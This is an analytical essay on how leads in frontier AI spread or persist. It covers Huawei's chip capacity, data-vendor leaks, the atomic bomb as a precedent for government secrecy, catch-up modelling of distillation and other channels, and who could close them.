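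One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye, who work for Epoch AI, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building to work out how much heat its computers could produce, and so how much electricity they could use. They used Huawei's sales over time to judge which chips the buildings contained. They estimated that the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C has about 76 percent of the computing power of an H100, so the whole site was equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000.

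Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much capacity in November 2026, and even at the top of the range, Horinger would have an eighth as much as Colossus 2. By Epoch's figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips to all customers by the end of March 2026. Together they would equal about 690,000 H100s, or roughly three-fifths of one American data centre.

Horinger also uses roughly twice as much electricity as Colossus 1 for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives its power as 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing. China has plenty of electricity, so this is a smaller problem for Huawei than making enough chips.

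Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which raises costs and leaves more chips unusable. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Memory is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in total computing power produced of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, so Nvidia's better chips would offset much of Huawei's gain in memory.

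People who agree on these figures can still disagree about the export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping them. It calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would match 37 sites like Horinger. Chan accepts that the controls have slowed Chinese developers, but thinks they may eventually speed up China's chip industry by giving it a protected market and urgent government support. He cites a plan to raise China's output of advanced chips from 20,000 silicon wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years. Both arguments could be right, because they concern different periods. Leads in AI last months, so China's shortage of computing power matters more over the next two years.

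Chinese chips are already useful for running models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, but has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026). Moving that work to Huawei's chips would free DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for training. Meituan, by contrast, says it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 Chinese chips, one of the claims Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

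### Data vendors and their customers' plans

Scale AI, Surge and Mercor hire people, including doctors, lawyers and scientists, to write problems, worked answers and marking schemes for AI developers. Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, writes that such vendors earn billions of dollars and describes the work as distillation from humans. Beren thinks China has enough experts to staff its own vendors if it needs them.

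A data vendor can narrow the gap between competing developers without revealing anyone's secrets. Once it has found and tested several hundred radiologists for one developer, it can offer the same people to another, which benefits from recruitment that has already been paid for. It can also sell the same ready-made set of tasks to several developers.

The instructions are more sensitive, because to get useful answers a developer has to tell the vendor which skills its model lacks and what a good answer looks like. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale had kept such material in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Some were manuals that Google had marked confidential, about weaknesses in its Bard chatbot, and others described work for xAI. A rival could have learned from them what Google was trying to fix, though no evidence has emerged that one did.

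That same month, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to stop using it, and OpenAI also wound down its work with the company. A vendor partly owned by one developer is much less useful to the others, so Scale's role as a shared supplier shrank before anyone had shown that Meta was learning its rivals' plans.

Mercor, a data vendor, had a more serious breach in 2026. It was worth $10 billion and supplied OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* links the attack to tampered updates of LiteLLM, a free library that lets programs use many companies' models through a single interface.

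The Mercor breach exposed contractors' biometric data and images of their screens. Meta stopped all work with Mercor indefinitely, according to AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Benzinga reports that OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the attackers had reached its training data. Even if the attackers had reached it, a competitor would still have to obtain the files and be willing to use them, and nobody has shown that this happened.

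Contractors have filed at least seven class actions against Mercor. One alleges that Mercor trained its clients' models on material that may belong to other companies, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If the allegation is true, the material may have come from contractors' other employers rather than from rival AI developers.

Cloud companies could learn a lot too. A host knows how many chips a customer rents and can tell from the chips' power use when a large job starts. It also controls the machines that hold the customer's weights, although encryption and access rules can limit what its staff read. There is no well-documented public case of a cloud company secretly passing one AI developer's methods to another. A host that did so would risk losing its other customers. That risk strongly deters Amazon but perhaps matters less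 to a company like SpaceX, whose main interest may be its own models.

The largest known transfer of technology from a developer to its cloud host is legal. An agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Microsoft also develops its own models, so OpenAI has given a potential competitor far more than any data vendor is known to have leaked. The partnership brought OpenAI money and compute.

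## Government secrecy and the precedent of the atomic bomb

A company can ask its staff to keep secrets and sue anyone who steals them, but a government can make a whole field of research secret. It can forbid publication, choose who works on a project and imprison anyone who talks. Some people therefore argue that leads in AI are short only because no government acted in time, and that one American project would now hold a decisive lead if the United States had classified AI research early enough.

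The atomic bomb is the main precedent. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, notes that officials often look to the Manhattan Project and the American nuclear monopoly for lessons about superintelligence. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. If an AI developer had a 49-month lead in December 2026, its rivals would be only as advanced as the frontier was in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The four-year nuclear gap supports the case for early classification only if secrecy produced it.

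### Where the four years came from

The Manhattan Project, which the United States ran with British and Canadian help, took about three and a half years, according to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, so it began in earnest around January 1942. Stalin turned a small Soviet research project into a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and his scientists tested a bomb four years later. The crash programme started about 43 months after the Manhattan Project and took about six months longer, so most of the American lead came from starting earlier.

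American secrecy doesn't explain most of that head start. By October 1941 a Soviet agent in London had sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian at Stanford University, says nobody acted on the report because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected it was disinformation. Stalin approved a modest project in September 1942. As late as May 1945, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, were asking for only 400 more people.

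Secrecy also left clues. The physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, correctly inferred a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Much of the secrecy was aimed at Germany, which never built a bomb, but Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, points out that Germany's failure isn't strong evidence that the secrecy worked.

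Secrecy helped delay the Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union was also fighting for survival and distrusted its own spies. Once it had a working reactor, it went on to test a bomb as quickly as the United States had. The first American reactor started in December 1942 and the first Soviet one in December 1946, and each country tested its first bomb about 32 months later.

### What the spies and the Smyth Report revealed

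In 1944 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Scientists there had found that plutonium from a reactor often splits spontaneously. The simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of metal into another, would therefore blow itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. The scientists turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. Fuchs told the Soviet Union about the problem and the solution, and in June 1945 passed on a detailed description of the bomb with its main dimensions. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who began spying as a teenager, separately described the same bomb and several ways to purify plutonium.

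The Manhattan Project's security officers listened to telephone calls and read letters, but according to Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015), they caught no spies at Los Alamos. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that historians had recently identified another Soviet spy in the project, Seborer, whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years.

The American government itself published some information in the Smyth Report, which came out on 12 August 1945. The report explained in general terms how the project had produced uranium and plutonium for bombs, but left out implosion. Its first edition included a sentence about an impurity problem in plutonium, and the next edition omitted that sentence. Soviet translators compared the two editions, and the deletion alerted them to the problem.

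The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had worked at Los Alamos, reviewed Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books in 1995. He wrote that Soviet scientists used both secret and public information, including the Smyth Report, to choose between possible methods. They also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which no secrecy law could have hidden.

### How much time espionage saved

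Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without spying, which would mean spies saved it roughly two to three years. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. If spies saved between six months and three years, perfect security would have lengthened the American lead from about four years to between four and a half and seven years.

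A CIA review of a biography of Fuchs calls the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet spying. That is a fair description of the bomb they tested, since Soviet scientists copied the American design to save time, but they may have been able to build another kind without spying.

Soviet physicists were already doing good work before the stolen designs arrived. In 1941 two of them calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium explosive, using a method that Peierls had published. Even with Fuchs's description, Soviet physicists had to check everything because they couldn't be sure it was reliable. Kurchatov was not allowed to tell most colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research and let them do the work. When former intelligence officers took credit for the bomb in the 1990s, the scientists published the secret record. They admitted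 that the stolen information had helped them avoid wrong approaches, but said it left many problems for them to solve.

How much time a stolen design saves also depends on when the materials are ready. Soviet factories produced their first plutonium metal in mid-1949, shortly before the first Soviet bomb test. Stealing a design would have saved no time if Soviet scientists could have finished their own by then, and 16 months if they had needed until the end of 1950. But spies had also supplied information about how to produce plutonium, so they probably saved time on the material as well.

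### The shortage of uranium

The United States and Britain also tried to deny the Soviet Union uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, secured 97 percent of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Steury (2005) explains in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that ore under Western control could be more than half uranium, whereas Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium ore.

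Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. Soviet scientists found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first reactor. Large deposits in East Germany then solved much of the problem. Mines in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe produced about 15 tonnes of uranium in 1945 and about 1,270 in 1949, and 61 percent of the 1949 total came from Germany. By 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them in mining or prospecting.

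The shortage slowed the Soviet project even though its scientists had much of the design. Groves had secured nearly all the known uranium deposits, but uranium turned out to be fairly common. Few people had looked for it before the war because it had little use, so prospectors could find new deposits.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American experts tried to predict how long their monopoly would last, and most of them overestimated it. Gordin and Steury report these forecasts, among others:

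| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Years too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | 2 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 1 to 4 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 or later | 3 or more |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Mid-1953 most likely | 4 |

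Groves had the fullest access to the project's secrets and made the worst forecast in the table. He had given other figures that autumn, including one of seven to ten years. Gordin explains that Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and how much industry a bomb required, and doubted that a country ruined by war could build one. He identified what would slow the Soviet Union, but underestimated how ruthlessly Stalin would move people and equipment to the Soviet bomb project. Szilard and Bethe had more respect for Soviet physicists than Groves did.

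The CIA made its last forecast five days before the Soviet test, despite having evidence that the Soviet program was moving faster than it predicted. A source at an East German chemical works had reported that the works was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The calcium went to a Soviet plant that produced uranium metal, and there was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But analysts trusted pre-war surveys, which indicated that the Soviet Union did not have that much ore. The United States also had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and Soviet secrecy hid most of the program's progress, so the Americans did not know how long their lead would last.

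### Secrecy law and the hydrogen bomb

Congress replaced wartime secrecy with a permanent system in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a civilian commission to control nuclear technology and a legal category called restricted data, which covered information on making atomic weapons and producing their fuel. This information was secret unless the commission released it, even if a private citizen had discovered it without seeing a government document. Lawyers call this "born secret". Anyone who passed it on with intent to harm the United States could be sentenced to death. But Fuchs had described the bomb to the Soviet Union more than a year before the act became law.

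The act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped design the bomb. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own and tested it in October 1952, more than seven years after the first American test and three years after the Soviet one. First-hand experience had given British scientists tacit knowledge that a stolen document lacks, but their country started later and spent less.

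The hydrogen bomb is a better test of peacetime secrecy. It gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The United States tested a large one in November 1952. In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some fusion, but it didn't test a design comparable to the American one until November 1955. The gap was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts, and either is shorter than the gap for the first bomb.

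Espionage doesn't explain the shorter gap. Fuchs passed on early American ideas in 1948, but they were misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. Shortly before the 1955 test, Kurchatov and others wrote to the Soviet leadership that they were trying a new principle and did not know whether the Americans had thought of it, though they guessed so from the power of the American explosions.

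President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, and Stalin approved a full Soviet effort within about four weeks. The United States kept stricter secrecy than it had with the atomic bomb and leaked little useful information, but its lead was shorter because the Soviet Union no longer started 43 months late.

By the 1960s, designing a simple atomic bomb no longer required secret information. In 1964 Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began the Nth Country Experiment. It paid three physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They finished in two and a half years, with three person-years of work, and the laboratory's experts apparently judged their implosion design credible. The physicists had two decades of published research to draw on, and they didn't have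 to produce plutonium, which had taken the Soviet Union most of its time. Control over plutonium remained valuable even after secrecy about the design had lost much of its value.

### What the monopoly was worth

The United States got little political benefit from its four years as the only country with the bomb. Carnegie Quarterly reports that American leaders discussed using the bomb as a "master card" in negotiations over Eastern Europe but never worked out a clear strategy. Stalin feared that the Americans would try this, and told his negotiators to show that they could not be intimidated. In mid-1948, while the Soviet Union still had no bomb, he blockaded West Berlin.

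Stalin also knew from Fuchs how small the American stockpile was. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, too few to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. A spy can thus reduce the value of a lead without helping the rival catch up, by revealing that the leader is not yet ready to use it.

One reply is that the United States could have used its monopoly to settle the contest but chose not to. Some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured a preventive war, but FAS observes that the West was not inclined to exploit its opportunity through deliberate attack or risky expansion. A more aggressive government might have built bombs faster and threatened to use them before the Soviet Union had any. The outcome may therefore reflect Truman's choices more than the limits of a four-year lead.

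But the United States may also have lacked the means. Holloway describes a Russian study that concluded that even the roughly 1,000 bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957, with about 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, it could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. If the study is right, the American arsenal would still have been too small when the monopoly ended, even if there had been no spies and the monopoly had lasted until 1951 or 1952. A superintelligent AI might give its owner usable power much sooner than the first few atomic bombs did, in which case the nuclear monopoly would be a poor guide.

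### Where AI differs

An AI project depends on advanced chips much as a bomb project depends on uranium, and a government can restrict both. Chips may be easier to control, because a country might find uranium by prospecting but has to develop the machines and skills to make chips. But chips have many civilian uses and millions of legitimate buyers, and a rival can rent them abroad. A government can restrict chips without classifying any AI research, as the United States has done.

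AI researchers would be harder to control than the Manhattan Project's scientists. The project recruited during a war against Germany and Japan, and scientists who wanted to build a bomb had no private employer to go to. AI researchers can choose between companies in several countries, and many already work outside their home country. A government that classified their work would have to persuade or compel them to stay. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in Situational Awareness (2024) that American laboratories compared their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than defence projects, and would struggle against a foreign intelligence service. Stronger security would help, but Soviet spies obtained the Manhattan Project's most important design despite its censors and armed guards.

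A nuclear explosion shows that a design works and roughly how powerful it is, but rivals can't query a bomb the way they can query an AI model. AI companies sell access to their models, so rivals can study the answers or train on them. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites two experts who see no nuclear parallel to the public release of such a widely usable technology. A secret project could stop rivals from copying its models this way by not offering them to customers.

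A government that took over frontier AI development and kept it secret would have to replace the money from customers and investors that pays for much of the compute behind today's models. Strict secrecy could also slow research. OpenAI built its early language models on a design that Google had published. If classification had stopped research from passing between those companies, the leader might have been further ahead of its rivals but less advanced than it is now.

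### When classification would have had to begin

A government that wanted to keep the basic design of language models secret would have had to act before June 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer. The researchers presented it as a better method for machine translation, and almost nobody then thought it could lead to a strategic weapon. Officials could not have known which of thousands of machine-learning papers to suppress, so they would have had to classify much of an international field that had published openly for decades. Nuclear physicists had a clearer warning, because the discovery of fission in 1938 soon led scientists in several countries to think of a bomb.

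By 2020 a government would have had stronger grounds to act, because OpenAI's scaling research and GPT-3 showed what larger models could do. Classifying this work would have hidden a valuable result, but the Transformer was already public, and Google and DeepMind could train similar models. Ben Cottier roughly estimates that silence from OpenAI would have delayed the next discovery by about six months, much less than the bomb's four years. A secrecy order would also have covered other American companies, so the delay for foreign developers might have been longer. But it would not have stopped Huawei, which published a Chinese language model with 200 billion weights in April 2021.

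The technical foundations of large language models were public by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A government could still have hidden later advances, such as the training methods behind reasoning models. But companies in several countries could already build these models, and ChatGPT's success encouraged the companies to spend more. Banning its release might have delayed that investment, unless a foreign company had released something similar first.

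Government secrecy has failed to prevent independent discovery in software before. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it classified, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published essentially the same method in 1977. Unlike the developers of the atomic bomb, they didn't need to obtain uranium or build factories.

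Early classification of AI might have lengthened the American lead, particularly if the government had also restricted chips sooner. But the atomic bomb is weak evidence that classification would have produced a four-year lead. The Soviet Union was late mainly because it was at war and its leaders doubted that a bomb was worth the cost. To delay rivals in the same way with AI, a government would have to keep them uninterested, which means it could not sell or even openly use what it had built.

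### Proposals for a national project

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers working in a secure facility. In November of that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme its top recommendation. The programme would aim to be the first to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task.

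The commission's proposal was mainly about money. MeriTalk reports that it asked Congress to allow multiyear contracts and wanted the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating. Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, adds that the commission stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no specific investment plan. Such a programme could help American companies build better models without addressing most of the ways their knowledge leaks out. Two commissioners were still promoting the idea when Axios (2025) interviewed them in February.

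American officials have since used the comparison for much more open work. Gibbons notes that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up science with AI, and the government described it as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Chinese site Huxiu reports that in July 2026 the Energy Department chose the mission's first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The White House put federal funding at more than $5 billion, less than 1 percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend that year.

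Others want to nationalise AI companies for different reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants to take a dangerous technology away from its owners. Public ownership wouldn't necessarily make the companies' research secret.

As of early December 2026, the United States is not known to have a closed national project to build frontier AI. A small one could exist in secret, but one large enough to overtake the leading companies would be hard to hide. It would need hundreds of thousands of chips and many well-known researchers. Competitors would notice if those researchers suddenly stopped publishing or changing jobs, as Flerov noticed the missing physics papers in 1942.

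## Which channels could be closed, and whether that would give a decisive lead

A government that never classified AI research could still try to close some of the channels through which capabilities spread, and a leading company could close others by itself. For this to give the leader a decisive lead, five things would have to be true:

1. The channel carries much of what followers learn from the leader.
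2. Someone has both the power and the incentive to close it.
3. Followers can't make up the loss through other channels or their own work.
4. The leader gains more from the closure than it loses.
5. The resulting lead is large and lasting enough to settle the contest.

The argument fails if any of these is false. Even if each had a 70 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be only 17 percent.

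### What closing a channel does to the gap

In the catch-up equation, the gap settles at (*a*<sub>L</sub> − *a*<sub>F</sub>)/*φ*, the difference between the two developers' own rates of progress divided by the catch-up rate. The earlier example used 14 points a year for the leader, 7 for the follower and a catch-up rate of 2, which gives a gap of 3.5 points, or three months. Raschka found a similar lag of 93 days between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public models in December 2026. Nobody has measured how much each channel contributes to the catch-up rate, so the shares used here are illustrative.

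If distillation supplied 30 percent of the catch-up rate, ending it would lower the rate to 1.4. The gap would then settle at 7/1.4 = 5 points, or about 4.3 months, extending the lead by less than six weeks.

If enough channels closed to cut the rate to 0.5, the gap would settle at 14 points, or 12 months. But it would widen slowly. After one year it would be about 6.5 months, and after two years about 8.7 months. Whoever closed the channels would have to keep them closed for years to get the full benefit.

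Followers would also respond. They might hire more of the leader's staff, study open-weight models more closely, or pay experts to write the training data they used to get from a rival's model.

| Change | Catch-up rate | Follower's own pace (points a year) | Settled lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 7 | 3.0 |
| Distillation ends | 1.4 | 7 | 4.3 |
| Distillation ends, and other channels restore half the loss | 1.7 | 7 | 3.5 |
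| Distillation ends, and the follower speeds up its own work | 1.4 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| Most channels close | 0.5 | 7 | 12.0 |
| Most channels close, and the rest restore a third of the loss | 1.0 | 7 | 6.0 |
| Chip limits halve the follower's own pace | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Chip limits halve that pace, and distillation ends | 1.4 | 3.5 | 6.4 |

A long lead is fragile because it depends on the catch-up rate staying very low. In the example, the lead falls from 12 months to six if the follower regains a third of the learning it lost. Measures that work in different ways also strengthen each other. Ending distillation adds 1.3 months and halving the follower's own pace adds 1.5, but doing both adds 3.4 months.

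### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay on competition between AI companies examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can make up the difference by using it more efficiently. It considers three ways the follower could do this, which are inventing better methods, replicating the leader's, and training on the leader's outputs (distillation). Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. To close a tenfold gap, the follower's gains relative to the leader's would have to multiply to ten. If distillation gave the follower a threefold relative gain, for example, the other two methods would together have to provide a further 3.3-fold gain.

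Invention is the only one of the three that could put the follower ahead. A company short of compute has a reason to try unusual ideas that might save a lot of compute, whereas a company with much larger training runs loses more when a risky idea fails. DeepSeek was short of compute when it developed latent attention and its reinforcement learning algorithm. But promising ideas need testing at scale, which favours companies with more chips, and those companies can also pay researchers more. Epoch reports that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Many of the most important advances came from Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, so Epoch expects companies with more compute to innovate faster, if anything.

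Followers can avoid much of the research needed to find out what works by replicating others' results. But richer companies can replicate too, and may do it faster. Epoch heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1. Epoch also cites an economics paper in which a 10 percent rise in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2 to 3 percent. Market value is a poor stand-in for AI capability, but an effect of that size gives little reason to expect spillovers to offset a tenfold gap.

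MiniMax and Zhipu AI both use most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, which suggests that followers need to run many experiments of their own rather than rely on copying alone. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that MiniMax devoted a relatively high share of its research compute to final runs, as a company that learns from others might, but that Zhipu didn't. Epoch AI had data on only three companies and called the evidence inconclusive.

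Epoch considers distillation the most promising of the three for a follower, but not enough to close a tenfold gap. Distilled models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts, and the leader can refuse to sell its best models.

Epoch concludes that the three together are probably not enough to compete at the frontier, though it admits that its evidence is limited and that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change the outcome. It thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, but it is less certain about the longer run because China may make or obtain more chips.

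This supports the idea that followers depend partly on what they learn from leaders. But it also means the leader can stay ahead even with every channel open. If Epoch is right that compute matters most, restricting followers' access to chips would lengthen the lead more than stopping them from distilling the leader's models or hiring its staff.

### Why followers might keep up anyway

Followers have already stayed closer to the leaders than their budgets would suggest. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says open models have been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones throughout their history. That is a longer lag than most recent estimates, but the article calls it remarkable that developers with far smaller budgets have kept the lag so stable.

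Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that losing access to American models wouldn't greatly hamper Chinese developers. Beren thinks getting a model started is rarely the main difficulty, and developers can do it using the model's own best answers. They struggle more with building varied practice tasks without loopholes a model could exploit, grading the model's attempts reliably, and keeping a large training system stable. They have to solve those problems themselves whether or not they distil.

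Interconnected, a technology newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, expects only a "temporary setback" for some of them. China has no large industry supplying expert-written training data, and one team there found local vendors' work too poor to use. But these vendors need little capital or advanced technology, so demand from AI developers could soon produce better ones. Interconnected expects independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to suffer most, because ByteDance and Xiaomi can use data from their other products. Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba ran the largest known campaign weakens this distinction, since Alibaba also has many other businesses.

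Interconnected also suggests that a country that wants to keep a competitor behind may do better to allow some distillation. That would make sense if a ban pushed followers to build a data industry that permanently raised their own pace. In the example, an increase from 7 to 9.1 points a year would cancel the whole benefit of ending distillation.

Moonshot's autumn release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a rough test of these arguments. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes two quiet months for Chinese models after American companies strengthened their defences, and says many people took the lull as a sign that Chinese progress had depended on distillation. Then Moonshot announced the model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. The release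 cut the gap between the best open and closed models on that index from 12 points to three.

佘 calls this the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. It is evidence against that claim, but Moonshot may have collected useful answers before the defences improved, so the next few Chinese models will be a better test.

A more theoretical objection is that extra compute may eventually stop mattering much. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a company that keeps increasing its spending on compute exponentially with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On a scaling curve like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, the error of both companies' models approaches the minimum that no model can avoid, so the difference in error shrinks towards zero even though the difference in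 compute keeps growing.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes the same three researchers, qualifies that result. It proves that scores with a ceiling always converge in this way. Under mild conditions, a score without a ceiling converges only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, an extremely slow-growing function of training compute *C*. Percentage scores on a benchmark therefore converge, but the length of task a model can complete may not.

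A small difference in accuracy can make a large difference in usefulness. If one model gets each step of a job right 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent, then on a job of 100 steps with no chance to correct mistakes, the first finishes 37 percent of the time and the second 90 percent. Someone who checks every step may hardly notice the difference, but someone who wants to leave the model working alone will pay a lot for it.

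Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have about 1.4 times its error rate. That gap could matter a great deal in a long cyberattack but very little in summarising a contract. The convergence results also describe the very long run, so a leader might secure a lasting advantage before the scores converge.

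### Who could close each channel

The channels that are easiest to close seem to have limited effects, while the most powerful measures depend on governments.

| Channel | How much it carries | Who could close it | What followers could use instead | Cost to the leader | Likely effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Unknown, but probably a lot for rich newcomers | Legislatures, by enforcing non-competes | Their own researchers, papers | Slower hiring from rivals | Small to moderate |
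| Papers | Less since the leaders became secretive | Each developer, for its own work | Other developers' papers, new staff | Some recruits and outside improvements | Small, and mostly achieved already |
| Independent discovery | Probably a lot for a few major ideas | Nobody | Does not apply | Sales, if it hides that a method works | None from guarding secrets alone |
| Distillation | Disputed | Leaders in part, more with government help | Open-weight teachers, experts, their own models' attempts | Checks that burden honest customers | About one month in the example |
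| Open weights | A lot for weaker developers, little near the frontier | Developers or governments, for future models only | Weights already released, distillation | Designs and models to learn from | Small against the closest rivals |
| Common suppliers | A lot, because rivals can buy the same chips | Governments | Smuggled, rented or home-made chips | Lost sales for its suppliers | Potentially the largest, for some years |

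Anthropic acknowledged in its February report on distillation that no company could stop the practice alone. IAPS makes a similar point and adds that distillation helps Chinese developers get around export controls, while advanced chips let them make better use of the answers they collect. Tightening one restriction therefore gives them more reason to evade the other. IAPS wants American chip policy to take account of this, including when Chinese companies rent chips outside China.

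No single group has the power to close off open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have pressed for more scrutiny of open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers can't withdraw or repair such models after release. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that the resulting rules could protect the largest companies from competition. The leaders' commercial interest gives lawmakers a reason to examine their proposals carefully, though the safety concern may still be valid.

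China could also close this channel. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, though they have announced no final policy. The paper points out that Western start-ups and developers use each new Chinese model as a base to build on, a teacher for distillation and a source of data. A Chinese restriction would therefore hurt the American companies trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. It could extend those two companies' lead over their American rivals without slowing China.

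### Withholding the strongest models

A leading developer can keep its best model off the market without a new law. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. A week later OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5.4 with stronger hacking skills for vetted users. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol more widely in July.

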